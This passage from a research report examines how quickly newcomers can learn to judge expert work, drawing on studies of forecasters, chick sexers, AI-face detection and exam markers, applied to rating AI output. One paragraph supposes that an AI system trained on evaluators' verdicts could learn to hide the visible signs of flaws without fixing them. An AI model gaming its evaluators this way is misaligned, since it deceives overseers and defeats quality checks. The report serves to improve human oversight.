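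The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught forecasters to begin with a reference class, a group of similar past cases. For example, to predict whether a leader will lose power within a year, a forecaster first checks how often leaders in a similar position have lost power. The training also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

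The table shows average scores in the tournament's second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

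Among people working alone, training lowered forecasting scores by about 8% (lower is better). This is a small gain, about what a forecaster would get by raising the probability they gave the correct answer from 52% to 54% on every yes-or-no question, which would lower their score from 0.46 to 0.42. Working in a team and waiting for new information each helped more than training.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed all four years of the tournaments. The training took no more than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The gain appeared in every year, but the organisers revised the training between years, and in the first two years forecasters could return to the material whenever they liked. The evidence therefore supports a benefit lasting one forecasting season, about nine months, rather than four years.

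Superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in the first year, improved much more than training alone could explain. The organisers grouped them into elite teams, and they stayed far ahead in the second year instead of falling back towards the average. Their results reflect both selection and teamwork. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also linked accuracy to cognitive ability, time spent thinking and frequent updating of forecasts.

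Tetlock's earlier finding about political experts concerned long-term forecasts, so these results don't necessarily contradict it. The tournament questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Each had a clear answer, and forecasters could follow their scores on a leader board.

### A less encouraging trial with peer reviewers

Judging AI output often means looking for errors in a long technical document, which is closer to peer review than to forecasting. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to a workshop, a self-taught training package or no training. They then sent the reviewers papers containing nine deliberate major errors.

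Soon after the training, trained reviewers found about three of the nine errors, while untrained reviewers found about two. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent. Trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection. Because every test paper was flawed, the trial couldn't show whether they would also have rejected more papers that were sound.

The forecasters learned a few habits that applied to almost every question, such as checking how often similar events happen. Reviewers have to find different faults in each paper, may need specific knowledge to recognise them, and seldom learn which ones they missed. Any of these differences might explain why the reviewers' gains faded, but no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of training.

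### Two raters with equal hours

Rating AI output has several features that Shanteau associated with expertise. A proof or legal memo stays the same while someone reads it, and raters may judge hundreds of similar pieces. But developers mostly pay raters to judge work whose quality the developers don't already know, so they usually can't tell raters afterwards whether they were right.

Suppose two raters each spend 100 hours judging AI-written legal memos, at six an hour. Half the memos cite many cases, and 30% of these are flawed, compared with 10% of the others, because the AI system tends to pad weak arguments with irrelevant cases. Both raters wrongly assume that the memos citing many cases are more reliable.

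One rater sees the correct verdict after each memo. If she keeps track of the citations, then after about 60 memos, or 10 hours, she will be able to tell that the difference in quality between heavily and lightly cited memos isn't due to chance. The other rater never sees a correct verdict. After 100 hours she has passed hundreds of heavily cited memos without learning that many were flawed. She has probably become faster and more confident, and she may also have become more consistent in applying the bad rule that heavily cited memos are sound.

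Raters without an answer key can still learn from errors they can find by checking. A programmer can run code and see it crash, and a lawyer can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. Developers can also mix in any items they have with known answers.

Even with perfect feedback, raters learn slowly when the cues are weak. If 12% of the heavily cited memos were flawed, compared with 10% of the others, the first rater would need about 3,900 memos to notice the difference reliably. At six an hour, that would take 650 hours. Someone who knew the pattern could explain it to both raters in a minute.

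## When can a short lesson replace years of looking?

Telling newcomers which cue to look for can save them a great deal of practice. The best-known demonstration comes from poultry farming. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching to avoid wasting feed on males, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only about a month later. In the late 1920s, Japanese experts discovered that a pinhead-sized swelling inside the chick's rear opening, known as the bead, differs between the sexes. Professional chick sexers look at it for about half a second, sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time, but they take years to become that good.

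In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked why the skill is so slow to learn. Biederman had studied published pictures of the bead on and off for almost two decades without working out how the sexes differed. The two psychologists visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male bead bulges outwards while the female bead is flat or hollow. Carlson agreed with their sketch of the difference.

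### One minute of reading

The experiment used 18 of these pictures, nine of each sex. Thirty-six students and university staff with no experience of chick sexing judged them all without feedback. Half then spent about a minute reading a one-page sheet that explained where to find the bead, which looks round in males, like a ball or a watermelon, and pointed or flat in females. Everyone then judged the same pictures again in a different order. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' experience also judged them.

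| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Newcomers who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

The newcomers also began to make the professionals' mistakes. Biederman and Shiffrar counted how many people in each group judged each picture correctly, then correlated the two groups' results across pictures. The correlation was 0.21 before the lesson and 0.82 after it. When they split the five professionals at random, the two halves correlated at only 0.57. The lesson had apparently taught the newcomers to use the same cue as the professionals, including in the pictures where it misleads.

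The experiment had two weaknesses. The two groups of newcomers came from different universities, so the researchers did not assign people to the lesson at random, though both groups started at about the same level. Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they used as the test. The rule matches how some sexers describe the bead, but a fresh set of pictures would have been a fairer test.

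The newcomers' lead over the professionals is also less impressive than it looks. The pictures came from articles illustrating rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had seen pictures of the bead before. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed newcomers' to 89.8%. Sexers can squeeze and release a live chick's bead and watch its shape change, which they can't do with a picture. In one picture a hollow bead looked as if it bulged, and all five professionals got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar thought their trainees were highly unlikely to match professionals at work, where sexers also need very skilled hands.

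### The last few per cent

The professionals estimated they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy. Reaching their best, about 99.4%, had taken between two and six years. They spent much of that time learning rare types in which the difference in shape is hard to see.

The last few per cent of accuracy mattered to hatcheries. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its chick sexers a cent for each chick they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they made money only if they were right more than 97.2% of the time. After a minute's reading, newcomers were right close to 90% of the time on pictures, which would have been too low for this hatchery.

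Rare types are slow to learn because people seldom see them. In a sample of 10,000 chicks, one difficult group of types made up 0.58% of the males, or roughly one in 345 chicks of both sexes. A sexer handling 1,000 chicks an hour would see about three in that time. A person reading six legal memos an hour would meet an equally rare flaw about once every 57 hours, and might not recognise it.

Better teaching might shorten this stage too. The sexers had learned on live birds, with experts checking their decisions, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would let trainees compare similar cases side by side instead of waiting for them to turn up. A collection of unusual flaws would do the same for people judging AI output, but somebody would have to find the flaws first.

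### Why exposure was not enough

People learn to recognise dogs and chairs without any lessons, yet farmers kept poultry for thousands of years without learning to sex day-old chicks. Horsey's explanation in *The art of chicken sexing* is that people pick up patterns unconsciously, but only among features they attend to. Nothing draws a person's attention to the shape of the tiny swelling that helps distinguish male from female chicks until a lesson points it out. Repeated exposure then makes the judgement quick and automatic. If this is right, people still need practice after a short lesson, but the lesson keeps them from practising for years on the wrong features.

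Experts can't always say what the right features are. When Britain began training people to identify aircraft in 1940, it already had enthusiasts who were very good at it. According to Horsey, they didn't know how they had acquired the skill or how to teach it, so the training centres had to work partly by trial and error. Carlson could at least point to the bead, but two psychologists had to turn his 50 years of experience into a rule that a novice could apply.

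Some rules are even quicker to teach. Biederman and Shiffrar show drawings of seven tanks, four from NATO countries and three from the Warsaw Pact, and explain that only the Warsaw Pact tanks have turrets that are completely rounded at the back. A reader can then sort all seven immediately. Someone would have to recheck the rule whenever either side introduced a new tank.

### Comparing faces

Passport officers and police often have to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. People recognise faces naturally, but they are much worse at it with strangers than with people they know. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026), a study of how people check matches proposed by software, summarises the research on training. It reports that the benefits depend on how people are taught, and that telling inexperienced reviewers to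 concentrate on particular facial features can make them more accurate.

Professional facial examiners learn to compare individual features instead of trusting their overall impression. A complete comparison takes time that many employers do not allow. A short lesson can teach a method that is slow to apply, so evaluators who have 30 seconds for each item may gain little from it.

People can also learn what to look for by classifying many examples and seeing the correct answer after each one. The psychologist Philip Kellman and his colleagues developed perceptual learning modules that teach this way in subjects including medical imaging. Learners can practise on hundreds of cases without waiting for them to occur at work, but somebody still has to supply the correct answers.

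### Spotting AI-generated faces

Experiments on AI-generated faces show how much the choice of cue matters. They test whether people can identify an image's origin, not its quality, but their reference standard is perfect because the researchers know which faces are real. Here, a hit means flagging an AI-generated face, and a false alarm means flagging a real one.

Several attempts to train people have failed or achieved little. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared three kinds of training: labelled examples, advice about common flaws, and the same advice with reminders. The trained groups were right about 60% of the time and an untrained group 51%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

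Gray and colleagues' own lesson took about five minutes. It pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, then gave people ten practice faces with feedback. Ordinary people who took it flagged 51% of the AI-generated faces, compared with 31% in a separate untrained group. But the averages imply that they also flagged about half of the real faces, so they did no better than chance. The untrained group did worse than chance because it tended to find the AI-generated faces more convincing than the real ones. The lesson corrected that error but didn't enable people to tell the faces apart reliably.

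The same lesson helped "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, more. Their hit rate was 64% with training and 41% without, and the trained group did clearly better than chance. A short lesson may therefore bring only some people to a useful standard.

University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a 15-to-20-minute programme that tries to correct how people interpret what they see. People tend to think that a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face must be real and that a memorable one must be fake, when the opposite is more often true. The programme also teaches people to ignore unhelpful signs such as smooth skin. In tests with more than 600 people, the training raised performance from below chance to above it, with more hits and fewer false alarms, and it was still effective 20 days later. Computer models that learned from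 the same cues reached 94%, so the cues contained more information than people could use after one lesson.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), 45 people learned from examples instead of rules. They saw about 100 faces labelled as real or AI-generated and rated each for symmetry, attractiveness, proportion, expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. Nobody told them how these qualities differed between the two kinds of face. All 45 got better at telling real from AI-generated in new faces, and a control study ruled out the possibility that they had improved just by practising the test. Their confidence also became a reasonable guide to their accuracy, which it had not been before.

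*People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that training raised people's success at picking out the one AI-generated face among three from 40% to 80%, when guessing would give 33%. A Canadian laboratory repeated the training online with equally strong results. Eric Mah, who worked on the Canadian study, told the student newspaper The Martlet that the training takes about thirty minutes. All the AI-generated faces came from a single image generator, StyleGAN3, and the researchers don't yet know how long the improvement lasts.

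Dawel and colleagues probably go too far in considering lessons about specific visual flaws largely ineffective. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute talk that covered flaws such as malformed hands, garbled text and impossible shadows. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), mostly because they wrongly flagged fewer real images. Earlier lessons had often led people to wrongly flag more of them. In one, according to Kamali and colleagues, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on fake faces but fell by 5 on real ones.

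All 32 analysts heard the talk, so the experiment can't fully separate its effect from that of practice. But the researchers swapped the two sets of images between groups, so the second test wasn't simply easier. The talk also warned the analysts not to rely too much on any single cue, which may have helped keep false alarms down.

### Lessons that fit one generator

A cue that reveals one AI system's output may be useless or misleading with another's. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared a general lesson with lessons about particular image generators in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. Their 524 participants each watched a video, answered practice questions with explanations, and judged faces from one generator. The general lesson had a five-minute video and ten questions, while the specific lessons each had a one- to three-minute video and five questions.

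The table shows how often people correctly judged a single face as real or AI-generated.

| Generator | General lesson: before → after | Specific lesson: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

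The general lesson made people worse at judging faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5. They became more suspicious of real photographs, probably because the lesson included flaws that this generator seldom produces. People who took the shorter, specific lesson improved. The advantage of specific lessons was clear for the two newest generators, but for the three older ones it could have been due to chance.

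Guo and colleagues had no untrained group, and their second test used different images from the first, so some of the improvement may have come from easier images. Easier images can't explain the difference between the lessons, because both groups saw the same images. Five months later, 342 of the participants took the test again without another lesson, and their accuracy had not declined significantly. They did about as well on images they had never seen.

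The results for StyleGAN3 are hard to reconcile with those of Gray and colleagues, who found that after training, ordinary people still did no better than chance with faces from the same generator. The choice of images may explain some of the difference. Guo and colleagues found that StyleGAN3 often draws the two sides of a pair of glasses differently, whereas Gray and colleagues excluded faces with glasses. Guo and colleagues also noticed strange oval and diamond-shaped patterns in the skin, which are clear only when the image is enlarged. A lesson about flaws works only if the images contain those flaws and people have the time and tools to find them.

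Such cues don't last. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) notes that a visual glitch can disappear after a software update or with a different prompt. People may then go on trusting a rule that no longer works. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) says many visual rules people rely on date from less sophisticated systems. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* reports that US adults correctly identify about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Newer images aren't always harder to identify, as the high scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 show, but a lesson needs retesting on each new generator.

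Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will last longer than individual flaws as clues, because image generators tend to produce average-looking faces. They have not yet shown that their training works on other generators.

### What this means for judging AI output

A short lesson can work for expert AI output when a few visible cues separate good work from bad. Some programming faults have such cues. For example, a program that pastes a user's text straight into a database command may let an attacker take control of the database. A newcomer could learn to recognise the usual form of this mistake fairly quickly, though not every variation on it. But advice about where to look won't reveal a flaw that leaves no visible sign, such as a precedent missing from a legal memo.

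Someone must also already know the cue, or have enough cases with known answers to discover it. Researchers studying AI-generated faces can produce as many labelled examples as they want, because they know which images they generated. Guo and colleagues found their cues by inspecting 500 real and 500 generated images. A developer who wanted 500 sound and 500 flawed legal memos would normally have to pay lawyers to read them all, and the lawyers might disagree about which were flawed.

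Specialists only have to do this work once for each lesson. If a lawyer spends 100 hours finding and checking a reliable cue, and 1,000 evaluators then learn it, the lawyer has spent six minutes per evaluator. This advantage is smaller if the developer releases a new model every few months and the lawyer has to start again each time.

The cue must also stay reliable once evaluators start using it. Chicks' anatomy doesn't change when sexers learn to read it, but developers train AI systems on evaluators' verdicts, so a system might learn to hide the visible sign of a flaw without fixing the flaw. Suppose evaluators learn that weak memos tend to cite cases without page numbers, and they mark down memos that do this. The next model may add page numbers to every citation, including those that don't support the memo's argument.

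## How quickly can newcomers learn to score work with a guide?

A single cue is rarely enough to judge expert work. An essay can have a clear structure and a weak argument, or the reverse, and a judge has to decide how much each matters. To help with this, exam boards give markers a scoring guide, also called a rubric or mark scheme, that explains what earns each score, often with sample answers. Large exams need hundreds or thousands of markers, and there are often too few experienced ones, so researchers have tested how well less experienced people can do the job.

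### Half an hour of practice

The fastest training in this report took about half an hour. In *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Attali (2016) recruited 48 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. None had substantial grading experience, though about two thirds had a university degree. They used a scale of 1 to 6 to score essays from a college-level test that gave students 45 minutes to argue a view on a general topic.

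The recruits could consult the scoring guide and a sample essay for each score, but they spent less than five minutes on this material before starting. They then scored 20 essays and saw the correct score after each one, with no explanation. The session took 32 minutes on average and also served as a certification test, a set of items with known scores that evaluators must pass before anyone uses their verdicts. Recruits earned three points for an exact match and one point for a score that was one away, and they needed 38 of 60 points to pass. Eighteen passed, and 14 of them went on to score 100 more essays on the same topic without feedback, which took each of them about two and a half hours.

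Attali compared these 14 newcomers with 16 experienced raters, who had scored thousands of such essays over at least nine months.

| Measure | Newcomers | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the reference scores | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Variation in scores due to differences between essays | 62% | 64% |
| Variation due to some raters being harsher than others | 5% | 10% |
| Remaining variation | 34% | 27% |

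The first row slightly favours the experienced raters, because the reference scores were averages of their own scores. Two other measures avoid that bias: how well each group's scores predicted the same students' results on a second essay and on a test of reading and reasoning. The groups did not differ significantly on either. The newcomers also relied less on essay length, which a rater can use as a shortcut instead of reading closely.

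Individual newcomers made more errors than experienced raters, but as a group they judged almost the same thing. In a statistical model of the scores, the underlying quality that newcomers judged correlated at 0.98 with the one that experienced raters judged. Most of the newcomers' errors were therefore not shared, so averaging several newcomers' scores would remove many of them. If the errors were fully independent, the average of two newcomers' scores would correlate with the reference scores at about 0.86, and the average of three at about 0.90, slightly better than one experienced rater.

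The recruits had also spent years reading and writing English before their half hour began. Attali thinks they learned little about the scoring guide and relied mainly on their own sense of good writing. The feedback probably taught them where one score ends and the next begins. In a 1961 study that Attali cites, 53 readers from several professions scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale without training, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores, while no essay in Attali's experiment received more than three. But the earlier study had more readers and a longer scale, which would widen the spread, and Attali had already dropped the weakest recruits.

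Nobody tested the recruits before the session, so the experiment can't show how much they improved. It also can't show whether they could score essays on a different topic, as working raters usually must.

### Teachers and everyone else

Meadows and Billington (2010) report in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* that examiners in the UK have been chosen largely by custom. They write in their introduction that AQA, one of the exam boards, normally wanted a relevant degree and at least three terms of recent teaching.

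In *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird (2013) studied 57 markers of a national English exam for 14-year-olds in England. The markers were English graduates, trainee teachers, teachers who had never marked the exam, and experienced markers. All attended two days of training, received feedback on ten papers, and marked the work of the same 98 pupils. The chief marker's marks were the reference standard.

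| Group | Correlation with chief marker, whole test | Shakespeare reading task | Shakespeare writing task | Same level as chief marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English graduates | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Trainee teachers | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 61% |
| Teachers | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 63% |
| Experienced markers | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 59% |

Teaching experience made no detectable difference on most of the test, but the graduates marked the two Shakespeare tasks less reliably, some of them much less. On the writing task, the least reliable graduate's marks correlated with the chief marker's at 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the least reliable experienced marker. Royal-Dawson and Baird suspect that these tasks depended on what pupils had covered in class, which only the teachers knew.

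The last column is a reason to be cautious about the others. Each pupil received one of six levels for the whole test, and even the experienced markers chose the same level as the chief marker only 59% of the time. A correlation mostly reflects whether two markers rank the papers in the same order. It doesn't show whether one marker is consistently too harsh, and it can be high even when many pupils end up with a different level.

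Everyone in this study had a degree in English or had trained to teach it, so it shows that markers can do without classroom experience but leaves open whether they need to know the subject. Meadows and Billington included people who lacked both. They had 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other subjects mark parts of an English exam for 16-year-olds. The four groups were equally accurate overall. The undergraduates were less consistent than the examiners, though some of them marked as well as the best examiners. Some questions were harder for particular groups to mark, and Meadows and Billington could not predict which ones from surface features such as the number of marks available.

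Two smaller studies followed newcomers as they learned. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (1998), Cushing Weigle tested eight new and eight experienced raters on essays by learners of English. Before training, the new raters were harsher and less consistent. Afterwards, the gap between the groups was smaller and most raters were more consistent, but some were still significantly harsher than others. In a 2011 study that Attali describes, Lim tracked 11 raters over months of real work. Some of the newcomers were too harsh, too lenient or inconsistent at first, but these problems disappeared in later months.

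*How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) followed 30 new raters through a semester-long certification programme at a large American university. Their performance went through three distinct stages rather than improving steadily, and the researchers compare the process to learning a language. A programme that tests its trainees only once could test some of them when their performance is temporarily poor.

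### Simple questions hide the difference

Good average results can hide a large gap on the questions where judgement matters most. For *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, Suto and Nádas (2008) recruited five groups of seven to nine people to mark an international biology exam for 16-year-olds. Each person marked 50 answers to each of 23 questions, after practising on a smaller set. The table shows how often their marks exactly matched those of the principal examiner, the senior examiner in charge.

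| Group | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 0.94 |
| Biology teachers new to marking | 0.92 |
| Biology graduates | 0.89 |
| Graduates in other subjects | 0.88 |
| People without a degree | 0.87 |

The most and least qualified groups differed by seven percentage points in how often they agreed with the principal examiner. But for 13 of the questions, markers only had to look for something simple, such as a particular word or number, and every group marked these almost perfectly. Nearly all the disagreement came from the other ten, where markers had to evaluate what the pupil had written. If we assume that everyone marked the simple questions perfectly, the averages imply that agreement on these ten was about 86% for experienced examiners and 70% for people without a degree. The gap on these questions would then be 16 points, and people without a degree would disagree with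 the principal examiner about twice as often as experienced examiners did.

Training can close much of this gap for people who know the subject. Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009), in *Thinking about making the right mark*, compared maths or physics graduates who had never taught or marked with experienced examiners, in groups of six. They marked 15 answers to each question, attended one meeting of five to six hours where the principal examiner went through the questions, and then marked 50 new answers to each. On the more complex questions, exact agreement changed as follows:

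| Subject | Graduates: before → after | Experienced examiners: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.79 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.87 |
| Physics | 0.67 → 0.77 | 0.76 → 0.79 |

The study had no group that marked without attending a meeting, so some of the graduates' gain may have come from practice. The gain probably didn't come from easier answers in the second batch, because the experienced examiners marked the same answers and improved little or not at all. One day of training brought these graduates almost level with the experts, but each graduate had already spent years studying the subject.

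### How a guide carries expertise

A marker with a good guide needs less expertise because the people who wrote the guide have already used theirs to decide which answers to accept. A biology question printed in the same journal issue as Suto and colleagues' study asks for three structures that exist in the cells of a plant root but not in bacteria. Its mark scheme lists about a dozen acceptable answers, including a nucleus, mitochondria and a cell wall made of cellulose. Markers must reject "cell wall" on its own because bacteria also have cell walls, though not cellulose ones. A marker who doesn't know this will still give the right mark by following the scheme.

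The people who write such a guide solve the problem, decide which answers deserve credit, and anticipate wrong answers that might look right. The marker only has to compare each answer with the guide. This may explain why Suto and Nádas found that, on the more complex questions, markers' general level of education predicted their accuracy better than their education in biology did, and both predicted it better than experience of teaching or marking. Suto and Nádas think the most important skill was probably interpreting the mark scheme as its author intended, which many graduates can do whatever they studied. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were so few markers and their education and marking experience partly overlapped.

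If guides carry expertise, more detailed guides should produce more accurate marking. *Tools for the trade* cites a 1983 study that found higher reliability when the mark scheme was more specific. Palermo (2022) provides larger but less direct evidence in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, which analyses American school tests scored by 1,329 paid raters in 2017. Raters used a guide written for the particular question when scoring answers that tested research skills, and a general guide covering many questions when scoring short pieces of writing. They scored the research answers slightly more accurately. But Palermo points out that writing quality is also more subjective, so the guides may not fully explain the difference.

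### Answers the guide did not foresee

A guide helps much less with an answer it doesn't cover. Suppose a pupil solves a geometry problem by a method that isn't in the mark scheme. The marker has to follow the pupil's reasoning, decide whether the method is valid, and find the error if it isn't. Suto and colleagues call this "scrutinising", and note that it can involve a lot of uncertainty and several readings. Here the marker needs to understand the mathematics, just as they would without a guide.

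Longer guides alone can't solve this. Royal-Dawson and Baird argue that nobody could list every acceptable answer to a demanding essay question, so the criteria for such questions are bound to be vague. They propose matching markers to questions. People without subject knowledge, or machines, would mark questions that have a complete list of acceptable answers. Subject specialists would mark those with vague criteria, and teachers would mark those that depend heavily on what pupils were taught.

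Even experienced examiners disagree when the guide doesn't clearly cover an answer. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues brought examiners together to discuss biology and English answers that had received differing marks. Gaps or vague wording in the mark scheme contributed to the disagreement over 48 of the 56 English answers and 15 of the 64 biology answers. One pupil, asked for features of fungal cells, gave two correct ones and two wrong ones. The mark scheme didn't cover this, so some examiners ignored the wrong features and others took off a mark. Another pupil wrote "mindset" where the mark scheme had "psychological effects", and examiners couldn't agree whether that was close enough.

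Guides can also encourage markers to look for words instead of meaning. One pupil wrote that blood constricts, instead of blood vessels, and some examiners gave the mark because the answer contained the right technical term. Lapses of attention, mostly of this kind, affected 23 of the 64 biology answers. Morin and colleagues chose difficult answers, mostly from papers that schools had asked exam boards to recheck, so these numbers don't show how common such problems are in ordinary marking.

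A similar problem appeared in England's national English tests in 1995, when the government hired outside markers after a boycott by teachers. The Tes article *Poor report untrained markers* describes an evaluation that found that markers regularly ticked literary terms even where the pupil evidently didn't understand them. The markers, who had received only brief training, also struggled with unusual answers. Rewarding terms in this way would be a particularly bad habit in someone who judges AI output, since a language model can use the right terms fluently in a wrong argument.

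### Work above the marker's own level

In all these studies, the markers could probably have produced work as good as most of what they were judging. English graduates marked the writing of 14-year-olds, and Attali's recruits, most of whom had degrees, scored essays by people taking a college-level test. In the biology study, even the markers without a degree were marking an exam for 16-year-olds. But a person judging an AI system's proof or legal memo may be reading work they could not have written and can barely follow. The marking studies therefore show that people can quickly learn to apply a standard to work they understand, but provide much weaker evidence about work they don't understand.

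A guide can still help with such work if an expert foresaw the answer. For example, a guide that names the decisive precedent lets a newcomer notice when a legal memo omits it. But an AI system that is better than the experts who wrote the guide will sometimes give a correct answer they didn't think of, and a newcomer who follows the guide will mark it wrong. Such answers may become more common as AI systems improve.

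Writing a guide is also easier to justify for school exams, because thousands of pupils answer the same questions. Royal-Dawson and Baird drew their sample from 36,810 papers. If the mark scheme for such an exam takes 40 hours of expert time to write, that comes to about four seconds per paper. Many requests to an AI system differ from one another, and it makes little sense to spend 40 hours on a guide for judging a single memo that a lawyer could write in ten hours. Guides for AI output are more likely to be worthwhile when many systems answer the same questions, or when one guide can cover many similar documents.

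### Selecting judges and training them

When newcomers do well after a training programme, the programme may have taught them to judge or only identified people who already could. Attali dropped 30 of the 48 recruits before the main comparison. The 14 who completed the comparison were not typical newcomers, and there is no way to tell how the 30 who were dropped would have done with another hour of practice.

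The training session was useful for choosing scorers. Among the 14 people, points earned in training correlated at 0.73 with later accuracy. The scores given by the seven people with the fewest points had a median correlation of 0.74 with the reference scores, compared with 0.82 for the seven with the most points.

Other studies suggest that a trial of the task predicts a person's accuracy better than their CV does. *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes and examinee responses* (Suto, Bramley and Black, 2010) reports a study in which the best predictor of a marker's accuracy was how much training they had needed to reach the minimum standard, ahead of education, teaching experience and marking experience. Palermo found that raters who did better on their certification tests were slightly more accurate in their later work, while education, scoring experience and current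 teaching made no difference.

But every rater in Palermo's study had a four-year degree and had already passed a certification test, so there was little variation left for background to explain. The remaining differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between the answers accounted for 22%. Once a programme has removed its weakest candidates, it may gain more by sending difficult answers to specialists than by searching for even better raters.

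Selecting evaluators with a test can raise a group's average accuracy without any teaching. Suppose 100 people apply to judge AI answers as sound or flawed. Fifty of them are right 60% of the time and the other 50 are right 80% of the time, so their average accuracy is 70%. They take a test of 20 items with known answers and need 15 correct to pass. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing, and someone who is right 80% of the time has about an 80% chance. On average, about six of the weaker applicants and 40 of the stronger ones pass, and the average accuracy of this group is about 77%.

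The same test works much less well when good judges are rare. If only ten of the 100 applicants are right 80% of the time, about eight of them will pass, along with 11 of the 90 weaker ones. More than half of the certified judges will then be weaker ones.

### How far to trust a certification test

Certification tests are usually short, so passing can depend a lot on luck. Attali (2019), in *Rater Certification Tests*, argues that we should expect their reliability to be relatively low, and reports data that support this. Palermo's raters had two attempts, each with a set of ten answers, and passed if they scored at least seven correctly in either set. The table compares that rule with two others, assuming a rater has the same chance of being right on every item.

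| Test | Passes if right 60% of the time | Passes if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10, with two attempts | 62% | 99% |
| 15 of 20, with one attempt | 13% | 80% |
| 75 of 100, with one attempt | 0.1% | 91% |

The real test was a little stricter than the first row suggests. Raters scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, and a rater who was off by two points on an answer automatically failed that set. This rule was useful because raters who made such an error in one set but passed the other were less accurate in their later work.

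A longer test better separates weak judges from good ones, but it needs more items with known answers, which can be expensive to produce. Attali's reference scores came from 16 experienced raters who had each read every essay. Exam boards can spread this cost over many markers. They also keep testing markers after certification by mixing answers with known scores into their ordinary work. In Palermo's data, these made up 5% of the answers raters scored.

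The choice of items matters as much as their number. If 10% of the items in a 20-item test are flawed, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a person who approves everything will score 18 and pass easily. That person would fail a test with ten flawed and ten sound items and a separate pass mark for each. But with only ten flawed items, a judge who catches half of all flaws would still find at least seven about 17% of the time.

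## What does rater training change, and where does it fail?

A certification test only identifies people who already judge well, while rater training is meant to teach the others. Most research on it comes from companies, where managers rate their staff, and from medical schools, where senior doctors rate trainees. Two raters often score the same performance differently because each has their own idea of what good work looks like.

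Early courses warned raters about common errors such as the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for all the others. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) report in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* that these courses reduce the errors but can also make ratings less accurate. One likely reason is that some people deserve high scores on every quality, and a rater who has learned to distrust that pattern may mark them down.

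Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, teaches raters a shared standard. It has become the most widely used type of rater training in research.

### A 45-minute session

A typical session for people who will assess managers takes about 45 minutes:

1. The trainer reads out a definition of each dimension, meaning each quality that raters will score, such as decisiveness, and describes the points on the scale.
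2. The trainer gives examples of behaviour at different levels. A manager who shows leadership might explain the purpose of a meeting and ask the employee for ideas.
3. Everyone watches a practice video of a manager who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, and scores each dimension.
4. The group puts its scores on a whiteboard and discusses them.
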